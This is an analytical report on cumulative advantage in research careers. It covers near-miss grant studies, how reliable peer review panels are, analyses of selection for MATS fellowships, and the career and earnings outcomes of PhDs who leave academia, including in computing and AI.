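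The effect was much smaller elsewhere. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the analysis with about 110,000 applications to six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. Among all applicants, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers later won another grant from the same funder. Among those who narrowly won or lost, 20% of winners and 18% of losers did so, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the overall gap therefore seems to reflect differences between the applicants. Results also varied by funder. In Luxembourg, 46% of narrow winners and 14% of narrow losers won a later grant, while at Canada's main health research funder, 38% of narrow winners and 50% of narrow losers did.

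Traag and colleagues also used a statistical model of all the applicants to estimate that an average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning and 29% after losing. Winning did not clearly raise reviewers' scores for later proposals. The evidence was therefore stronger for the Dutch finding that losers stop applying than for the idea that reviewers favor past winners. However, most of these funders had no strict cutoff, which makes the narrow groups less comparable than the Dutch ones. Traag and colleagues also could not follow people from one funder to another, so they could not distinguish losers who applied elsewhere from those who gave up. The Dutch effect may also have been unusually large because the Veni belongs to the main source of grants for young scientists in the Netherlands, leaving losers with few alternatives.

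### Citations after a prestigious appointment

A grant brings both money and prestige, and a near-miss comparison measures their combined effect. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) isolated the effect of prestige by studying articles already in print when their authors became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private research organization. The appointment is a major honor in the life sciences and also brings resources, but those resources could not have improved articles that were already published.

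Azoulay and his co-authors paired each article with a very similar one by a scientist who had been a close contender for the appointment, then compared the two articles' citations before and after the announcement. According to MIT News, the appointment raised citations by 12% above the expected level. The effect faded quickly and was largest for articles published shortly before the appointment. The estimate was considerably larger when the researchers compared scientists without also matching their articles, which suggests that studies without this matching exaggerate the value of prestige.

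The increase was greater for articles that appeared in less prominent journals, covered new areas of science, or combined several fields. It was also greater for winners who had been less well known. Readers seem to rely on an author's reputation mainly when the work is hard to judge. A prestigious award might therefore matter more for a beginner with almost no record, but Azoulay and colleagues did not test this, because the institute's investigators are already established scientists.

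### American applicants who narrowly missed a grant

Some people who narrowly lose seem to do better afterwards. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 scientists who narrowly won an NIH R01 grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. All had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 11 characteristics measured before the decision, including their publications and the standing of their institutions.

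A narrow loss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points, though some of these people may have continued research with other funding. The losers who remained published about as many papers as the remaining winners, although they received $0.29 million less per person from the NIH in the first five years. Over those five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The losers' papers averaged 32.3 citations, compared with 27.0 for the winners' papers.

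One explanation is that failure made people work harder or taught them something. Another is that the weaker losers left, which raised the average of those who stayed. Wang and colleagues tested this second explanation by removing people from the winning group until the same share of each group remained. They removed winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, to raise the winners' average as much as possible. The losers' papers still had 17% higher odds of being highly cited. Wang and colleagues concluded that the loss of weaker applicants could not explain the whole advantage.

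This test equalizes how many people leave each group, but not which kinds of people leave. Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 losers, and half of each group would do excellent work whatever the grant decision. All 50 excellent losers stay, along with 10 others, so 83% of the remaining losers are excellent. Seventy winners stay regardless of how their work is going, and 35 of them are excellent. Removing 10 of the weaker winners leaves 60, of whom 58% are excellent. The remaining losers still look much better, even though losing improved nobody's work.

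Wang and colleagues have some evidence against this. The losers and winners who stayed had similar records before the decision. In their preprint, a group of clear winners started with stronger records than the narrow losers but performed about the same as them over the following ten years. This suggests that the remaining losers improved, not just that the narrow winners got worse. But people may decide whether to stay based on how their research goes after the rejection, which earlier records would not show.

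Traag and colleagues found evidence for this kind of selection at the six funders they studied. Among narrow winners and losers who applied again, the losers had higher citation rates between the two applications. When the researchers included people who did not apply again, winners and losers had similar citation rates. One would expect this if losers mostly try again when their work is going well. In comments eLife published with *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a reviewer said the losers' advantage seemed to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund.

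Selection is therefore probably the better explanation for much of the American result. Even if failure improves some people's work, the gain may only offset the loss of those who leave. If 80 of 100 winners and 67 of 100 losers stay, and each writes 20 papers, then at the American rates the winners produce about 213 highly cited papers and the losers about 216. The near-miss studies give narrow losers little reason to think they are less able than narrow winners, but they do not show that everyone who gives up would have succeeded by trying again.

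### Short contracts and bad luck

Early luck could matter more when scientists have to prove themselves again every year or two. Petersen, Riccaboni and colleagues, in *Persistence and uncertainty in the academic career* (2012), explored this with a simulation of 1,000 equally able scientists who compete for 1,000 opportunities to publish in each period. In the main version, a scientist's chance of getting an opportunity is proportional to an appraisal of their past work:

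appraisal = (papers one period ago × e^(−c)) + (papers two periods ago × e^(−2c)) + …

The number c determines how quickly old work loses its value. Petersen and his co-authors represent a tenure system by setting c to 0, so that every past paper counts fully. They represent short contracts by setting c to 1, so that a paper from the last period counts for 0.37, one from two periods ago for 0.14 and one from four periods ago for 0.02.

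Suppose one scientist publishes a paper in each of ten periods, while another publishes one in each of the first seven and then none. If all past work counts equally, the second scientist's appraisal is 70% of the first's. With c at 1, it is only 5%, so the second scientist will probably miss the next opportunity too and fall further behind.

A quarter of simulated careers ended before reaching 98% of the maximum length with full memory, but before reaching 2% with short memory. In the short-memory simulation, a few scientists who were lucky at the start survived and took most of the opportunities, although all were equally able. A similar pattern appeared when the simulation kept full memory but gave scientists with strong records a more than proportional advantage.

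The simulation shows that appraising researchers over short periods can end careers early after a random bad spell, but not how often this happens in real universities. Petersen and colleagues compared their model with the publication records of 200 leading physicists and 100 assistant professors, and found that it reproduced how output grows and fluctuates. But all 300 had been successful enough to enter the sample, and the researchers did not compare people on short and long contracts. The model also assumes that employers offering short contracts judge only recent work. An employer offering a two-year job can still read a candidate's whole publication list, in which case one bad year would do much less harm. The German institutes whose fixed-term contracts last 20 months on average would fit the model only if their renewal decisions depended mainly on recent work.

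### The universities that train professors

Prestige may also help people before they win any grant. In the hiring analysis cited by the engineering study, a fifth of universities had trained nearly 80% of new US professors. If those universities had also produced 60% of all PhDs, their graduates would have been about 2.7 times as likely as others to become professors, but if they had produced 80%, their graduates would have had no advantage.

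Even a large difference in the odds would not show that hiring committees favor famous names. Prestigious departments can choose among more applicants, so their students may already have been stronger when they arrived. These departments may also train students better, since they tend to have more money and well-known professors. Finally, committees may prefer their graduates more than these advantages justify. This is plausible because a new PhD has a short record, and readers in the Howard Hughes study relied more on reputation when quality was uncertain. All three explanations predict the same concentration of hiring. Researchers could compare the careers of students who were narrowly admitted to a prestigious department with those of students who narrowly missed admission. This would remove most of the difference in initial ability, but would still combine the effects of better training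 and a better name. An experiment in which committees judged identical applications with different university names could measure the effect of the name alone.

### Machine learning and AI safety

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure cumulative advantage in machine learning or AI safety careers with a near-miss comparison. Some people complete several AI safety fellowships, which is consistent with a Matthew effect, but able applicants would also win repeatedly even if earlier fellowships gave them no advantage.

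Fellowship programs could run such a comparison if they kept their rankings and tracked both the applicants they accepted and those they narrowly rejected. MATS mentors rank their own applicants, so there would be many small cutoffs, but researchers could combine them by comparing the applicants ranked closest to each cutoff. Rejected applicants can often enter another program within months, which would shrink the measured effect of any single fellowship, so researchers would have to record what those applicants did next.

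The study would also need many people. If AI safety had a gap as large as the Dutch one in applications for the next grant (59% against 40%), researchers would need about 105 people on each side of the cutoffs to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of statistical significance. To detect a gap of 20% against 18%, they would need about 6,000 on each side, three times the number of fellows that Kairos and Constellation expect the whole field to train in 2026.

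## How reliably panels pick grant and fellowship winners

Near-miss comparisons work because panels can't reliably separate applicants close to the cutoff. In general, panels judge applicants well if different reviewers give the same application similar scores and people with high scores go on to do better work. Reviewers could agree and still be wrong, for example if they all overrate confident writing. But if they disagree widely, their scores can't predict much, because an application's score depends largely on who read it.

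### How far reviewers agree

*Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) describes and criticizes an experiment with 150 NSF proposals that Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published in 1981. They took 25 funded and 25 rejected proposals from each of three fields (chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics) and had new reviewers rate them. The original and new groups each averaged between three and four reviewers per proposal. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.60 to 0.66, depending on the field.

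Cole and his co-authors then ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by each group's ratings. A quarter of the proposals fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, which they counted as a reversal of the funding decision. Random ratings would have reversed half the decisions, so the researchers concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on luck.

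Harnad objected that the reversals only dramatize the correlations. If ratings follow a normal distribution and the two groups' averages have a correlation of r, then

share of proposals that change halves = arccos(r) ÷ π

where the angle is in radians. Correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 give 27% to 30%, close to the quarter that Cole and his co-authors counted, so Harnad was right that the two results are the same finding. He also pointed out that NSF officials read reviewers' comments as well as their ratings, and that more reviewers would have brought the averages closer together.

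The gain from extra reviewers depends on the reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between applications. If this is r, the reliability of the average of k reviews is

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, estimated r from four Norwegian funders' records of about 135,000 reviews and found that it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders averaged 3.5 to 4.7 reviews per application, which raised the reliability of the average score to 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers.

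A reliability of 0.50 means the average scores of two separate panels would correlate at about 0.50. If the funder funds half the applicants, about two-thirds of the winners would win again with a new panel. If it funds only a tenth, about a third would. Luck therefore plays a larger part when competition is tougher, even if the reviewers are just as good.

Training reviewers might not help much. Hesselberg and colleagues found that correcting for every reviewer's general strictness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how individual reviewers judged particular applications. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15% more than others, possibly because they noticed more debatable points.

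Reliability can be low even when reviewers give similar scores. At the Norwegian foundation Dam, reviewers' scores differed from an application's average by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, but the reliability of a single review was 0.18. At the Kavli Trust, which used only 12 reviewers, the average difference was larger, at 1.00 point, but reliability was higher, at 0.26, and scores varied about twice as much between applications. Pina, Hren and Marušić, in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (2015), found very high agreement in a large European fellowship and grant scheme, and suggested that the high quality of the proposals might partly explain it. When nearly every proposal is good, reviewers can give similar scores without knowing which proposal is best.

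### Whether scores predict later work

Two studies of the same NIH data seem to reach opposite conclusions. Li and Agha (2015; annotated for students in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*) examined 137,215 R01 grants the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each application had a percentile score ranking it against others its committee had reviewed, with 0 the best. Li and Agha compared grants reviewed by the same committee in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants, experience and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) predicted 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The difference in citations was about 20% before the adjustment for applicants' records. Most of it remained afterward, so reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that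 was not in the applicants' CVs.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because few weaker applications now get funded. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Fang and his co-authors also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half. The NIH scores had an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Even among grants with a score of 0, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

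These results are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' data, a grant with a percentile score of 5 received on average about 96 more citations than one with a score of 15. But citations vary much more than that between grants. In Li and Agha's sample, the median grant had 116 citations and the mean was 291, with a standard deviation of 574. A difference of 96 is useful to an agency that funds thousands of grants, but it barely helps predict which of two grants will do better.

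The choice of grants also matters, because leaving out scores above 20 removed a quarter of the sample and made the remaining scores much more alike. Fang and his co-authors suspected that even the small correlation they found was partly coincidental, because citations per paper rose over the years while funding cutoffs became stricter. These trends would not explain Li and Agha's result, because they compared grants from the same year.

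### How selection hides a correlation

Restricting a sample to people with similar scores usually weakens the correlation between scores and later performance. This problem, called range restriction, affects almost every study of selection because researchers rarely see how rejected applicants would have performed. Height, for example, would be a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall.

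If a program selected people on the score alone, and the score has the same relationship to performance across the whole pool, the correlation for all applicants is

u × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among those admitted, and u is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of admitted people's scores. If r is 0.3 and u is 2, the correlation for all applicants is 0.6 ÷ √1.27, or about 0.53. The test would then explain 28% of the variation in performance across the whole pool, compared with 9% among those admitted.

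In the NIH result, the 1% of variation that scores explained corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. The correction raises this to about 0.4 for all applicants, because their percentile scores run evenly from 0 to 100 and have a standard deviation of about 29, compared with about 5.6 among the top 20 percentiles. The corrected figure is probably too high, because Li and Agha found that differences in score mattered most near the top and less further down. It is still below the 0.5 assumed in the earlier example of how much a field gains from a larger pool of applicants.

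Range restriction is also a problem for studies of student admissions. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025), in *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, tried to predict outcomes for 4,659 graduates of 80 US programs that train people as both doctors and researchers. They used college grades, medical school admission test scores, years between college and the program, and other characteristics. None of these, alone or combined, predicted who would finish within eight years, choose a specialty in which many people do research, or later work somewhere that suited the training. In a smaller dataset from two universities, adding the admissions committees' overall ratings didn't help predict which 70 of 593 students would leave without both degrees.

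All of these students had been admitted, which Brass and colleagues list as a limitation. An earlier study at Vanderbilt University, *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*, had the same limitation and found that test scores did not predict graduate grades or publications. But grades in the national data ran from 2.09 to 4.00, and comparing students in the top fifth with those in the bottom fifth did not improve the predictions. A narrow range of grades therefore can't fully explain why the predictions were weak.

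People with low grades may have got in because they were exceptional in other ways, and this can hide a real effect of grades. Suppose a research program has equal numbers of applicants with each combination of strong or weak coding and strong or weak research skills. Strong coding adds 1 point to a person's performance and strong research skills add 2. In the whole pool, strong coders average 2 points and weak coders average 1. The program admits everyone with at least one strength. All the strong coders get in, so they still average 2 points. The only weak coders who get in are strong researchers, so they also average 2. Coding improves performance, yet it has no correlation with performance among those admitted. The range restriction formula cannot correct this, because it leaves a correlation of zero at zero.

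### Selection at MATS

The most detailed evidence from AI safety is *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (May 10, 2026), a collection of 31 short analyses of MATS applications, mentor ratings and fellows' later careers. It has no named author, and MATS does not appear to have published a statement about it. Some of the written summaries contradict the tables. According to one summary, application data explain less than 25% of the variation in mentor ratings in every cohort, but the table next to it includes figures of 34% and 26%. The tables are more reliable because they show the calculated results directly.

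Mentors rated each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the program's mission. One analysis, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, compares fellows' average ratings with their scores on a commercial coding test they took when they applied. Another, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, combines the coding score with education, technical background and, in the two later cohorts, central reviewers' scores.

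| MATS cohort | AUC of the coding test for admission | Correlation of the coding test with mentor ratings | Variation in ratings explained by application data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

An AUC of 0.70 means that, 70% of the time, a randomly chosen applicant who was admitted had a better coding score than a randomly chosen one who wasn't. This is partly circular, because MATS used the test in its selection. The correlations with mentor ratings are each imprecise, because they come from only 57 to 71 fellows per cohort. Their average over the three cohorts is about −0.09, with a 95% range of roughly −0.23 to 0.05. Among the people MATS admitted, a higher coding score was therefore at most a small advantage.

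The MATS analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The evidence doesn't fully support this, since weak coders may have been admitted only if they were unusually good at research, as in the example above. The test could also be useful for excluding people who can't program well enough, whom the mentors never rated. MATS has kept a coding test for its 2027 applicants.

The figures in the last column of the table are probably too high, because a model with several features will fit a small group partly by chance. With p meaningless features and n people, it explains on average p ÷ (n − 1) of the variation. The model seems to use about five features for the 57 fellows in cohort 7, so random numbers would explain about 9%, slightly more than the 8% the real data explained. For cohorts 8 and 9, with 67 and 55 fellows and about nine features, random numbers would explain about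 14% and 17%. After the standard adjustment for this, application data explain roughly none of the variation in cohort 7, 23% in cohort 8 and 12% in cohort 9. Central reviewers' scores were available only for the two later cohorts, so human judgment may have added information that the coding score and education did not.

### Whether mentor ratings are a fair yardstick

A weak correlation with mentor ratings may be due to flaws in the ratings. According to *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single underlying factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, depending on the cohort. If the ratings were unrelated, the figure would be about 25%. The paper's explanation is a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes one aspect of a fellow's work also rates the fellow highly on others. This is plausible, since there is no obvious reason why better researchers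 should be more committed to the program's mission. But some fellows may really be good at several things, and the ratings can't be used to distinguish this from a halo effect.

Mentors also rate people they helped choose. Each mentor sees only a few fellows, so a 7 from one could mean the same as an 8 from another. If half of the variation in ratings is this kind of noise, even a perfect measure of the fellows' ability could explain only the other half, and an application process that explained 23% of the total would be doing fairly well.

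Mentor ratings correlate only weakly with other measures of success. Reviewers grade the research plans that fellows write during the program. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between these grades and mentor ratings in the three cohorts, and almost no correlation between the grades and how many papers fellows later publish. Mentors and graders may value different things, or one of the two measures may be mostly noise.

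As a more independent check, Anthropic and OpenAI set a five-hour research engineering test for some of the finalists in the summer 2026 cohort. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the results with MATS's own application score, which gives half its weight to research skills. Among the 87 people who completed the test, the correlation was 0.05, with a 95% range of −0.17 to 0.26. The coding test had a slightly higher correlation, 0.15, but this could also be due to chance. Everyone in this group had already passed several rounds of selection, which severely restricted the range of scores and can weaken correlations. An engineering test may also miss much of what makes a good researcher.

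Later publications would be a measure of success that does not depend on a mentor's opinion. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for predicting which fellows publish after the program, and describes central reviewers' ratings of publication records as a consistent signal. However, the models were tested on the same 50 to 80 fellows per cohort used to build them, so they look more accurate than they would be with new applicants. People who have published before may also publish more because they know how, whatever the quality of their ideas.

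### Screening out and ranking

Noise in panel scores matters less when applicants are far apart. Suppose scores have a reliability of 0.50 and both scores and true quality follow normal distributions. If one applicant scores two standard deviations above another, the higher scorer has a 92% chance of being the better applicant. If the gap is 0.2 standard deviations, the chance is 56%. A panel can therefore be fairly confident in rejecting someone far below the cutoff, but not in choosing between two people just above and just below it. This is one of the arguments for choosing by lottery among good applications.

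Some evidence suggests that panels are also better at recognizing weak applications than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81% to 82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the best. Part of this gap would appear even if reviewers chose at random. If two reviewers each approved a random fifth of the applications, the second would reject 80% of those the first rejected but approve only 20% of those the first approved. The reviewers' scores differed more for poorer applications, so they agreed that these should not be funded but disagreed about how bad they were.

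Li and Agha found that NIH panels' scores distinguished best among the highest-rated grants, which does not support a simple rule that panels can screen but cannot rank. Grants with scores near 0 produced 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than those with scores near 10, about double the average number, while the difference between scores of 20 and 30 was 0.0004. Fang and colleagues likewise found that grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest. Panels may recognize a few outstanding proposals but have trouble ordering the many good ones below them. Li and Agha found no sign that scores screened out rarely cited papers, but they studied only funded grants, so they could not see what rejected proposals would have produced.

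MATS has the same gap in its evidence. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the application score has an AUC of 0.82 for predicting which empirical-track applicants at least one research group would rank, but only 0.68 among finalists. The higher figure doesn't show that the score screens well, because MATS used the score to choose finalists, so most applicants with low scores never reached the mentors. Both figures also measure how well the score predicts mentors' choices, which might not match how well the applicants would have done in the program. MATS could test the screening by admitting a few randomly chosen applicants from below the cutoff and having their research judged by assessors who don't know their scores.

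## What happens to PhDs who leave academic research

How much a researcher loses when a funding panel or hiring committee rejects them depends largely on the job they take next, and biologists and machine learning researchers have very different alternatives.

### Jobs outside universities

Only about 1.9% of people with doctorates in science, engineering and health who lived in the United States were unemployed in 2021, and 76.3% worked full time, according to Robinson-Hamm (2023), in *NSF Releases 2021 Survey of Doctorate Recipients*. These figures cover professors and postdocs as well as people who left universities. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, which runs the survey, counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks or are on layoff, so the unemployment rate leaves out those who have given up looking.

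Records that follow the same people for years show more about their jobs. Kahn and Ginther (2017), in *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine*, linked the 1981–2013 waves of this survey to the questionnaires people had filled in when they graduated. Their sample was 10,402 people who earned US biomedical PhDs between 1980 and 2010, in subfields where more than 60% of graduates take a postdoc. The table shows where those with jobs worked about ten years after the PhD.

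| | Started in a postdoc | Skipped the postdoc |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 35.1% | 44.0% |
| University research off the tenure track | 14.7% | 7.2% |
| Doing research in any sector | 72% | 45% |

Only 27.4% of the former postdocs had tenured or tenure-track research jobs, so many of those still doing research were doing it elsewhere. Among researchers outside universities, 94% said their job was related to their PhD. Of the former postdocs, 28% did no research, but the share whose training goes unused is probably lower, since a drug regulator or a college teacher may use scientific training every day without doing research. Unemployment was 1.6% among former postdocs and 0.8% among people who had skipped the postdoc, a difference that could be due to chance.

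Canadian data are more limited. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, annually surveys those that grant doctorates. Its *Doctoral Programs* covers 140 people who earned computing PhDs in Canada in 2024–25. Departments knew what 74 of them were doing: 46 worked in industry, 21 in academia and 4 elsewhere or for themselves, while 3 were unemployed. The resulting unemployment rate of 4.1% is very imprecise. Of the 73 graduates whose location departments knew, 36 had stayed in Canada and 21 had moved to the United States. A survey limited to Canadian residents would miss many of these careers, and the data Kahn and Ginther used likewise omit people who left the United States permanently.

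### The earnings cost of a biomedical postdoc

Kahn and Ginther also estimated how much income people gave up by starting in a postdoc. People who held a postdoc within three years of the PhD spent an average of 4.5 of their first eight years as postdocs. During the first four years after graduating, their median salary was $44,724 in 2013 dollars, compared with $73,662 for people who went straight into other jobs. Over four years, that difference adds up to about $116,000.

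The two economists compared PhDs of similar age, sex, family situation, citizenship and field who had graduated at about the same time. They also adjusted for signs of ability, such as the rank of the person's department and how long the PhD had taken. Ten years after the PhD, people who had started in a postdoc still earned $12,002 a year less than those who had not. The gap remained statistically significant for the first 13 years.

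The next table shows the total losses over 15 years for people in three kinds of job. Kahn and Ginther discounted later income, because a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in ten years.

| Sector ten years after the PhD | Income lost over 15 years | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| University research off the tenure track | $128,297 | 17% |
| Government and nonprofits | $161,142 | 17% |
| Industry | $239,970 | 21% |

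Part of the later salary gap reflects experience, since ten years after graduating, a typical former postdoc has spent only about half that time in regular jobs. Within each sector, the salaries of former postdocs and of PhDs who skipped the postdoc converged between 8 and 15 years after the PhD. Employers outside the tenure track thus seem to give some credit for a postdoc, but less than for the same number of years in an ordinary job.

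People who took postdocs may still differ from those who skipped them in ways the comparison doesn't account for. A graduate offered $90,000 is more likely to skip the postdoc than a classmate offered $60,000, even if their academic records are identical, and would probably earn more later either way. Kahn and Ginther answer that the people who took postdocs had stronger academic records, so the true loss could be larger than their estimate. They also considered whether people who take postdocs might be better at academic research and worse at other work. If so, former postdocs should earn more in university research jobs off the tenure track, but they earned less. This answer is only partly convincing, because few people who skip a postdoc take such jobs, and those who do may have unusual skills.

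Skipping the postdoc closes off most routes to a professorship. Only 7.6% of people in tenured or tenure-track research jobs had skipped it, and most of them earned their PhDs before 1995. But among people who earned PhDs from 2001 to 2003 and took a postdoc, only 21% were in such jobs ten years later. If an industrial scientist gives up $240,000 to take a postdoc and gets nothing from it but a 21% chance of a professorship, they break even only if the professorship is worth about $1.1 million more to them than the industrial job. Many people do get other benefits, such as a visa or several years of research they enjoy.

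Kahn and Ginther conclude that postdocs fit a tournament better than an investment in skills, because people who invest in skills normally earn more later. Almost all newer professors have done a postdoc, which suggests that people accept the low pay partly to compete for faculty jobs. This is stronger evidence of a tournament than low pay alone, since laboratories would also pay little if they had many people to choose from.

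### Who leaves after a postdoc

In *Where postdoctoral journeys lead*, Duan, Memon and colleagues (2024) compared postdocs who left academia with those who stayed. They matched a publication database to résumés on an online professional network and found 45,572 people, from many countries and all disciplines, who had gone from a PhD to a postdoc and then to either a faculty post or a job outside academia. Of these, 41% had left academia. *PNAS* published the final version in 2025. In an accompanying commentary, *Rethinking postdoc careers through the science of science*, Youyou and Feng (2025) call it one of the few attempts to study successful postdocs with data on this scale.

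This does not mean that 59% of all postdocs become professors, because the researchers left out people without a public résumé and people whose careers took other paths. The second group probably includes many who stayed at universities as staff scientists or in further temporary research jobs. *Postdoctoral T32 training is correlated with obtaining an academic primarily research faculty position* reports that at one leading American research university, fewer than half of postdocs stayed in academia, and fewer than a quarter got faculty jobs that consisted mainly of research.

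Postdocs who published at a lower rate than they had as PhD students were more likely to leave, whether their earlier rate was high or low. Duan and colleagues also looked at "hit" papers, those among the 5% most cited in their field in at least one year before the person's first faculty job. People with a hit were much more likely to stay, and a hit from the postdoc mattered more than one from the PhD. The researchers conclude that the postdoc is at least as important as the PhD in determining who has an academic career.

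However, the direction of cause is uncertain. A postdoc who decides in the first year to join a company has little reason to write more papers, so publications might fall because the person is leaving. Someone who leaves early also has less time to produce a hit. The researchers acknowledge that luck plays a part, since supervisors may give new postdocs projects that happen not to work. They also describe the 41% as unrelated to qualifications, because there are not enough posts for everyone. The number of posts does limit how many people can stay, but their own results suggest that publication records affect who stays.

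### How many scientists stop publishing

*Quantifying attrition in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) used publication records alone to follow a much larger group. It covered scientists in 38 mostly wealthy countries, 142,776 who published their first paper in 2000 and 232,843 who did so in 2010. They worked in disciplines from mathematics to medicine, and all had published at least two papers. The study counted scientists as leaving science in the year after their last paper.

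| Still publishing after | 5 years | 9 years | 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who started in 2000 | 67.7% | 51.5% | 29.4% |
| Men who started in 2000 | 71.3% | 56.7% | 33.6% |
| Women who started in 2010 | 63.3% | 41.4% | – |
| Men who started in 2010 | 63.8% | 42.4% | – |

Of everyone who started in 2000, 30% had stopped within five years and 48% within ten. Women in that group stopped sooner than men, though not in every field. In biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, 58.3% of women and 48.6% of men had stopped within ten years, compared with 47.9% of women and 46.9% of men in physics and astronomy. Among people who started in 2010, the overall gender gap had almost disappeared.

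The 2010 group seems to have left much faster than the 2000 group, with 58% gone after nine years compared with 45%. Some of this difference may come from the method. The data ended in 2022, so someone in the 2000 group who paused after 2008 had 14 years to publish again, while someone in the 2010 group who paused after 2018 had only four. Anyone who took longer would count as having left. Departures in the 2000 group also rose near the end of the data, from 4.4% of the remaining men in the twelfth year to 7.2% in the nineteenth, which would be expected if some were only pausing. The comparison after five years is more reliable, because even the 2010 group then had eight years to publish again, and it still shows an increase from 30% to 36%.

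As in the earlier publication studies, people who stop publishing have not necessarily left science. Kwiek and Szymula point out that some stay at their university to teach or run departments, and that others publish in journals the database does not cover. Conversely, a company scientist who publishes counts as still in science.

Many of the early departures were probably never attempts at a research career. The first four years of publishing often fall within a PhD, so a student who writes two papers, graduates and takes the industrial job she always wanted would count as a departure. Local customs also affect the figures. Among women in medicine who started in 2000, 42% in Germany were still publishing after ten years, compared with 69% in Poland and 72% in Portugal. German medical students often do a research thesis before going into practice, which could explain much of that gap. The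 publication data are therefore most useful for comparing fields and generations, and are a poor measure of how many people failed to get the career they wanted.

### Computing PhDs and industry

Most new computing PhDs now take jobs in industry, according to the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey. Responding US departments awarded 2,093 of these degrees in 2024–25, and the survey's job figures cover only the graduates whose jobs the departments knew.

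| First job | Number | Share of known |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 935 | 61.7% |
| Academia | 488 | 32.2% |
| Government | 44 | 2.9% |
| Other or self-employed | 37 | 2.4% |
| Unemployed | 11 | 0.7% |

Departments did not know what another 578 graduates were doing. Industry's share would be anywhere from 45% to 72%, depending on how many of them had gone there. Graduates who have trouble finding work may be less likely to stay in touch with their departments, so unemployment could be higher than reported. Departments answer the survey on their students' behalf. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) gives the survey's average response rate among US institutions as 73%, compared with over 90% for the federal questionnaire that new PhDs complete themselves.

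These figures cover all of computing, although AI and machine learning are the most common specialties among new graduates. Stanford University's 2023 AI Index reported similar shares for PhDs who specialized in AI, with about 65% in industry and 28% in academia.

According to recent federal figures, new computer science PhDs with industry jobs expected a median salary of $180,000, while those starting postdocs expected $70,000. A year as a postdoc therefore costs a typical graduate about $110,000, well over twice the gap that Kahn and Ginther found in biomedicine, even after adjusting for inflation. The cost may be smaller for people who had no industry offer or a poor one.

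Companies can also offer better conditions for some kinds of research. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argued in *Science* in 2023 that industry increasingly dominated AI research because it had more computing power, data and skilled researchers. Love of research gives biologists a reason to accept low pay and stay at a university, but it could lead machine learning researchers out of academia, because those who want to train very large models may have to join a company to do it. Universities keep their advantage for people who want to choose their own questions or whose work needs little computing power.

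Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who moved from North American universities to companies between 2004 and 2018. They found that students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was clearest when the professors who left had tenure, came from top universities or worked on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI systems. Gofman and Jin think the most likely explanation is that students learned less about AI. This would harm students even if the professors did more valuable research at their new companies.

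### How a good outside option changes the tournament

PhDs who could earn more outside academia have good reason to leave early. A computing PhD who fails to become a professor can take a higher-paid industry job, so the failure may cause little financial harm. But someone who spends three years in postdocs first has given up a great deal of income.

The queue is shorter when people give up sooner. In the earlier example, 300 people entered each year to compete for 100 posts, a third of the losers gave up each year, and the queue grew to 700. If two-thirds of the losers give up instead, the queue settles at 400. Each year 100 people get posts and 200 leave, as before, but only 100 stay to compete again, instead of 400. One entrant in three still succeeds eventually, but the chance of getting a post in any one year rises from one in seven to one in four. The very different numbers of postdocs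 in computer science and biology fit this pattern, although funding also differs between the two fields.

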